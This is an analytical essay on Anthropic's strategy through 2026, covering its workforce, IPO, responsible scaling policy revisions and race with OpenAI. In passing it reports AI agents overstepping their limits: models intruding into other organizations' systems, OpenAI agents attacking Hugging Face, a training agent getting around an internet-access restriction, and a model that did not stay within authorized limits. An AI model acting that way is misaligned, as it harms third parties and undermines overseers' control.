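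Employees who joined because of a promise have reason to protest if the company breaks it. They also know more than customers do, and the company cannot easily replace them.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had worked on capability, spending three years at the two companies on pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that his post on X got 159 million views. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

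Within days, Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development and promising to admit embedded evaluators. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) presents the essay as a response to Coxon. The resignation may have affected the essay's timing more than its content. OpenAI had published warnings the weekend before Coxon's post, and Anthropic had spent the summer dealing with its models' intrusions into other organizations' systems. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) credits both Coxon and the chief executives with the surge of public attention that followed.

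Employees had also supported a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Amodei's essay used almost the same phrase, but in Zvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let evaluators in regardless of what other companies do, and will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing, when he promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Any employees who wanted the company to slow down had not yet succeeded. By then METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

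Their influence may also be shrinking, because METR attributes much of the acceleration to AI itself. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, in September 2026 Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The few people who decide what Claude should work on may become even more valuable. But if models take over most of the work that only a small number of people can do now, a resignation or a poor reputation among researchers will harm the company less.

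### Growth, wealth and the split of November 2026

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026. More than four in five of its staff had therefore joined in less than two years, even if nobody left, and they joined when the company was already becoming a commercial success. Many of the newcomers do ordinary corporate work. SignalFire (2026) finds that the leading AI developers now have a similar share of sales, marketing and design staff to big technology companies, and a larger share of recruitment, finance and legal staff.

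As a company grows this fast, the share of employees who joined mainly for its mission probably falls, because only so many qualified people care deeply about catastrophic risk. Their number can still rise, though. If, hypothetically, the share fell from 60% of 940 employees to 20% of 5,300, the number would grow from 564 to 1,060. Anthropic would then have more people for safety research, but they would be a minority in any internal argument.

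Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five people are too few to represent a staff of thousands, and former employees may be more critical than current ones. But Anthropic itself warns investors that rapid growth, competitive pressure or the loss of senior staff could erode its culture. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

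The staff have also become rich. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates their combined equity at $232 billion, or almost $44 million per employee. If that total includes the founders' stakes of more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Early employees presumably hold much more than recent ones.

An employee with $5 million in shares loses $500,000 if a delayed release cuts the share price by 10%. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that the founders and employees might use their joint power over the Long-Term Benefit Trust in a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model for more testing. Staff who once pressed the company to be careful could then help it overrule the trust, which was meant to keep it that way.

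Wealth can also make staff more independent, since someone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign on principle. Some employees, like the founders, plan to give much of their money away, though the founders' pledges to donate 80% of their shares are not binding. People who plan to donate still have a conflict of interest, because a higher share price means more money for their causes, which may include AI safety.

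Many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. Its members came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. In November 2026 Nolan reported a bitter split between Anthropic and the wider AI safety movement. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, said that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI without human direction.

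The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had published a statement accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over employees, investors and the public while retreating from its commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes that the signatories included people who want AI development to speed up and people who want it to slow down. Co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI were among them. The statement is therefore a poor guide to what safety researchers think. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and wanted AI companies to compete on safety.

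The split is more between Anthropic and its former outside allies than among its own staff. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complains that the listing has enriched many employees who are still effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. But outside allies used to send Anthropic recruits, and a young researcher whose mentors call the company dangerous may now need higher pay to join. The recruitment figures don't yet show this effect because Zeki's data stop in August, before Coxon resigned.

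### Whether careful researchers speed up the race

Some critics in the safety movement object to the whole strategy because, they argue, researchers who join a frontier company to make AI safer mostly help it build stronger models sooner. Before founding Anthropic, Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. He, Leike and others also helped develop a method of training models on human judgements of their behaviour. They intended it partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

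Defenders of working at such a company reply that safety researchers need access to frontier models, that careful people can influence decisions from inside, and that someone less careful would take the job if they refused it. The last point is hard to reconcile with the argument that a safety reputation helps a trailing company by attracting researchers. If the company can easily replace a careful researcher, hiring one does little to speed up the race, but a reputation that attracts such researchers also does little to close the capability gap. If it cannot easily replace them, the reputation is valuable, but the critics are right that joining speeds up the company.

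The effect of a hire also depends on where the researcher comes from. Someone who leaves a university for Anthropic adds to the total effort going into frontier AI. A move from OpenAI to Anthropic doesn't add to that total, but it may still make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose lead shrinks can take fewer precautions without falling behind. The leader also loses one of the people most likely to argue for caution. The move makes the industry safer only if the challenger uses its new strength more carefully than the leader would have, or if the leader improves its own safety work to keep the rest of its staff.

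## What happens when the leader pulls further ahead

Caution sets a challenger back most when the leader is pulling away. Each month the challenger waits for a safeguard widens the gap, and past a certain point buyers will not return however much they trust it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, published on 24 February 2026, addressed this problem by making the company's duty to hold back depend largely on how far ahead of its rivals it was.

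### From the 2023 promise to version 3.0

In its 2023 submission to the British government, Anthropic said its commitment to pause when safeguards were not ready was perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with a narrower one.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
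| Rivals' dangerous models | No excuse for Anthropic's own | Can form part of the case for going ahead |
| Standard for future models | Lists of safeguards, written level by level | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, recommended to the whole industry |
| Anthropic's own plans | Requirements | Public goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which the company can change |
| Reporting | Test results "where possible" | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

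Anthropic still makes some promises that don't depend on what other companies do. It says it will keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025. Most of its staff can read the full risk reports, and an outside firm will check about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. Outsiders can therefore check more of what Anthropic does than they could in 2023, although the company now promises less.

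### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Its working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will then delay until it can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead". In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a convincing safety argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

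Suppose OpenAI has a highly capable model and Anthropic is three months away from one. The first promise doesn't apply, because Anthropic is not in the lead. The second applies only if OpenAI, and every other company that has such a model or soon will, can show that its model is safe. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. So is doubt about what competitors are doing, since both promises require clear or strong evidence about other companies' secret work. A developer that is behind is therefore largely free to go ahead.

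A third promise is that Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match a rival's safeguard if it is much better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could match it at similar cost. Anthropic will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

The first promise closely follows the logic of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. The argument for selling trust instead requires a company to be more careful than the leader while it is behind. Anthropic may still choose to do this, but a customer can no longer point to a written promise to pause in that position. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and version 3.4 still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

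### The case for the change and the case against it

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was much harder than it had expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The second reason was that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the policy's higher requirements alone. RAND, a research institute, had judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

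Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

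Futurism suggests that Anthropic may be heading down the same path as its rivals. The main objection to the rewrite is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before that point. Anthropic itself says the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, had "not yet arisen". A customer or recruit who trusted the company because it had bound itself in advance has reason to trust its other promises less.

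OpenAI had loosened its policy in this way before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic, the challenger, therefore adopted an exception that the leader already had, whereas in a race to the top the leader copies the challenger's stricter rules.

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also expects outsiders would see a pause as a false alarm, because the evidence of danger is ambiguous. He thinks meeting the old policy's higher standards in time might have required stopping for years.

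His claim about rivals depends on how they react. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 18.5%. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, that chance falls to 14.3%. But if the other three gain its customers and researchers, speed up, and each become riskier, the benefit of stopping shrinks. It disappears once each remaining developer's risk reaches about 6.6%. The defence therefore holds only if rivals would become more dangerous, or if the careful company would lose work that was making everyone safer.

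Anthropic makes the second argument in the policy itself, where it says that careful developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research. That is plausible for a pause of years, but much less convincing for a delay of a few weeks to finish a set of tests, since a company would hardly lose its place at the frontier in that time. Version 3.0 removed the general duty to accept either a long pause or a short delay.

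Karnofsky's other main argument is about honesty inside the company. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He does not think this led the company to make unreasonable judgements. But a test is less useful when the people running it are under pressure to avoid one of the results, and a company that can publish bad news without having to shut down may publish more of it. Outside reviewers could check over time whether the risk reports are more candid than the old assessments.

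### The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has at different times been well behind OpenAI, level with it and ahead of it, so its history gives a rough idea of how much the capability gap matters to customers. The table uses scores published by the companies and estimates of business use from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Date | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's model | Share of business use: Anthropic | Share of business use: OpenAI |
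|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Claude 2: 78.5% on MMLU | GPT-4: 86.4% on MMLU | 12% | 50% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus: 86.8% on MMLU | GPT-4: 86.4% on MMLU | 24% | 34% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4: 72.5% in coding, 75.5% in maths | o3: 69.1% in coding, 88.9% in maths | 32% | 25% |

The shares cover full-year 2023 and 2024, and mid-2025. The scores are only roughly comparable, since companies choose how to run their own tests, and OpenAI later judged the coding test, SWE-bench Verified, unreliable.

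Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4's score on general knowledge a year after GPT-4 came out, so by that measure Anthropic was about a year behind OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic already had a reputation for safety and published its strictest policy that September, but it had only 12% of business use. Its share doubled as it caught up with GPT-4. It passed OpenAI's share after it took the lead in coding, although it was still behind in mathematics.

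The timing suggests that Anthropic's market share, like its revenue, rose more because of its models than because of its safety promises. Some of the customers behind its 12% share in 2023 may have accepted a weaker model from a company they trusted, but Claude 2 could also process several times as much text at once as GPT-4, which was a good reason to buy it for long documents. Anthropic also hired salespeople and found new distributors during these years, so the gap between models cannot explain the whole rise.

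By December 2025 Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $300 billion, according to Semafor. In June 2026 Axios put it ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but warned that the lead could be "fleeting". By then Anthropic was no longer clearly the challenger.

### The third quarter of 2026

OpenAI took the lead from Anthropic when it began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Anthropic responded with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and in October Zvi judged that Anthropic again clearly had the best model available.

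Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The revenue figure comes from an amended prospectus of 2 November, which raised it from the $16.8 billion first reported. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would be 4.7 times as large a year later.

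The figure looked weak compared with Anthropic's recent results. Its half-year revenue implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, an increase of more than 140%. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

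Astra can explain some of the slowdown in September, but hardly a slow July. It was available for at most 28 of the quarter's 92 days, and OpenAI released it in stages. Most customers would have needed more than 28 days to test a new supplier and move their work.

Zvi gives two other causes that explain more of the weak quarter. Many users had disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, so Anthropic's models were losing ground in practical use before Astra appeared. The 30-day data rule also kept some regulated companies from using Fable 5 throughout July and August. Prediction market estimates of Anthropic's value fell by only about 4% on the news, which Zvi takes as a sign that traders already knew about Anthropic's difficulties.

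These explanations have different implications for a company that sells trust. If the models were the problem, Anthropic's reputation did not make up for falling slightly behind. If the data rule was the problem, a safety measure slowed growth. Quarterly revenue does not show how much each contributed. Because Opus 5.5 followed Astra so quickly, the quarter also does not show what would happen if Anthropic fell a year behind again.

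### Challengers that stayed behind

Other companies, including Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Mistral, have sold some form of trust to businesses and governments while remaining well behind the frontier. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, does not sell anything yet.

| Developer | What it promised | Distance from the frontier | Later position |
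|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere (Canada) | Security: models that run on a customer's own systems | In March 2025 it compared its new model with GPT-4o, which was ten months old | $240 million in annual recurring revenue at the end of 2025 |
| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | Answers that users can trace to their sources, and European control | In 2023 it compared its largest model with GPT-3, from 2020 | From 2024, mainly software that helps organizations use AI models, including other companies' |
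| Mistral (France) | Open models and independence from American suppliers | In May 2025 it claimed at least 90% of the performance of a three-month-old Claude model | More than $400 million in annualized revenue in early 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence (US and Israel) | Safety work free from commercial pressure | Unknown, because it has released no model | A $32 billion valuation in April 2025, with no product |

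The companies supplied most of these figures themselves. CNBC took Cohere's revenue from a memo to investors, and Mistral's chief executive gave his company's figure to the Financial Times.

Mistral and Cohere show that a developer can trail the leader and still find paying customers. But Anthropic's annualized revenue in February 2026 was $14 billion, about 35 times Mistral's. Mistral and Cohere also sold product safety or control, which benefit the buyer, and neither made protection from catastrophe its main selling point.

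National control is also different from caution. A European ministry may choose Mistral because the US government cannot cut off its access, regardless of how carefully Mistral tests its models. The American order of June 2026 that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models gave such buyers a stronger reason to choose Mistral than any safety rating could. This advantage does not shrink when American models improve, and an American developer cannot copy it by spending more on testing.

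Aleph Alpha is closer to a test of selling safety, because it offered to make a model's answers easier to explain, which should appeal to government offices that have to justify their decisions. But it was years behind, and in 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough to build a business on. Its fate fits the idea that a developer can fall too far behind for trust to make up the difference, though it also had far less money than its American rivals and might have struggled whatever it promised.

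Safe Superintelligence avoids the problem because it has no customers to lose. It can fall behind as long as its investors still believe that it will eventually succeed. Those investors may be backing Sutskever's record as a researcher more than his caution, and outsiders can inspect almost nothing. Despite its freedom from commercial pressure, the company still has to compete for staff, and in 2025 Daniel Gross, a co-founder and its chief executive at the time, left for Meta.

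### A challenger that competed on speed

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, took the course that the race models predict for a company that is behind. In 2024 it built a data center with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which led several tests, but did not publish the usual safety documentation with it. Researchers at rival companies criticized the omission. Speed brought xAI close to the frontier within about two years.

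By 2026, however, xAI was also renting computers to a competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion under terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, the payments would be about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. That is more than half of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

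xAI would probably not rent out so many chips if its own customers needed them all. It seems to have acquired computing power faster than demand for its models grew, while Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. This contrast is weak evidence that caution is a better strategy than speed, because Anthropic's success owed more to its coding tools than to its caution. The arrangement also makes Anthropic a major source of income for xAI, one of the least careful developers, which can spend the money on its next model.

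### When the leader holds back

OpenAI's training pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 made it harder to contrast a fast leader with a careful challenger. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in part of the training that prepares its newest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI paused all other training of its most capable models and any work in which those models used tools.

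At the end of that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) adds that Sam Altman signaled OpenAI would not go public while safety risks were mounting.

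Withholding a finished model is more convincing than publishing a policy, because the company gives up sales. But OpenAI acted only after serious incidents, and a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems has legal and political reasons to stop. A developer that prevents such incidents deserves more credit than one that reacts well to them. Even so, a buyer comparing suppliers in October could see that the company with the weaker reputation for safety had just held back a flagship model.

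OpenAI also had no clear lead at the time, since Opus 5.5 had come out days earlier, so a rule like Anthropic's first promise would have let it release GPT-6.1. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe a safety policy would lead any frontier company to unilaterally slow down significantly. OpenAI's pauses do not refute him, since they lasted weeks and followed an emergency, but they show that a leading company will sometimes stop while its rivals continue.

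His prediction about rivals was more accurate. None of the pauses led Anthropic to postpone Opus 5.5. Yet OpenAI does not seem to have lost its place by waiting, because outside testers were rating its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December. The episode suggests that a company near the front can survive a short unilateral delay, which weakens the case for dropping a promise to delay. A poorer company, or one already a year behind, might not have recovered so easily.

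### A call to slow the whole industry

On 12 September, nine days after Astra's release began, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided researchers used the time to make AI systems follow human intentions more reliably (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, an agreement among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman and Musk supported the call.

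Anthropic's position that everything beyond the evaluators has to be industry-wide follows the same reasoning as version 3.0. If Anthropic were two months behind and stopped alone for six months, it would end up eight months behind. If every developer stopped for six months, Anthropic would still be two months behind but would have had half a year to win customers on something other than capability.

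A joint slowdown would therefore suit a challenger. Amodei asked for one just after a rival had released a better model, which could suggest self-interest, but Anthropic also had something to lose because it had Opus 5.5 almost ready and retook the lead ten days later. The proposal would have hurt whichever company expected to be ahead next, and in September nobody could be sure which company that was.

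With continuing access, the evaluators could make the second step more realistic by confirming that a training run has stopped. Companies will not slow down together unless each can see that the others have done so. Without such checks, a developer could announce a pause and keep training in private, gaining on every competitor that actually paused.

### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The first trade, at $111.50, valued the company at around $2 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

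The founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold most of the voting power, so new shareholders who dislike a delay can complain or sell their shares, but they cannot order the company to move faster. Most founders and large holders must wait up to a year before selling, so they could not sell during that time if a delay lowered the share price.

The listing also gave Anthropic enough money for a pause of moderate length. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected about $79.4 billion from the public offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to six technology companies. The total, about $237 billion, would cover its $69.8 billion in commitments for computing and other infrastructure over the following 12 months three times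 over without any revenue. Anthropic could also keep selling its existing models during a pause in training.

A long pause would be much harder to afford. Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion, The Tech Portal reports, nearly four times its cash after the listing. Many of the contracts require payment even if the company doesn't use the computers. Anthropic made these agreements expecting rapid growth, and most of the money has to come from future sales or new investors. Version 3.0 no longer contains the 2023 promise to keep a pause affordable.

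Anthropic's sales also depend on new models. In a draft of its prospectus, the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary for staying competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It also said in the draft that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff. Zvi describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed to do this. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

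Anthropic answers that it can make AI safer only by building more powerful AI, a position that The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* calls a paradox. A company that believes this thinks falling behind would harm safety as well as profit, so it can regard almost any delay as dangerous, including one that its own test results support.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required. He added that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", and he made no exception for a competitor that was ahead. The written policy of February contains that exception, and only a board decision can change it.
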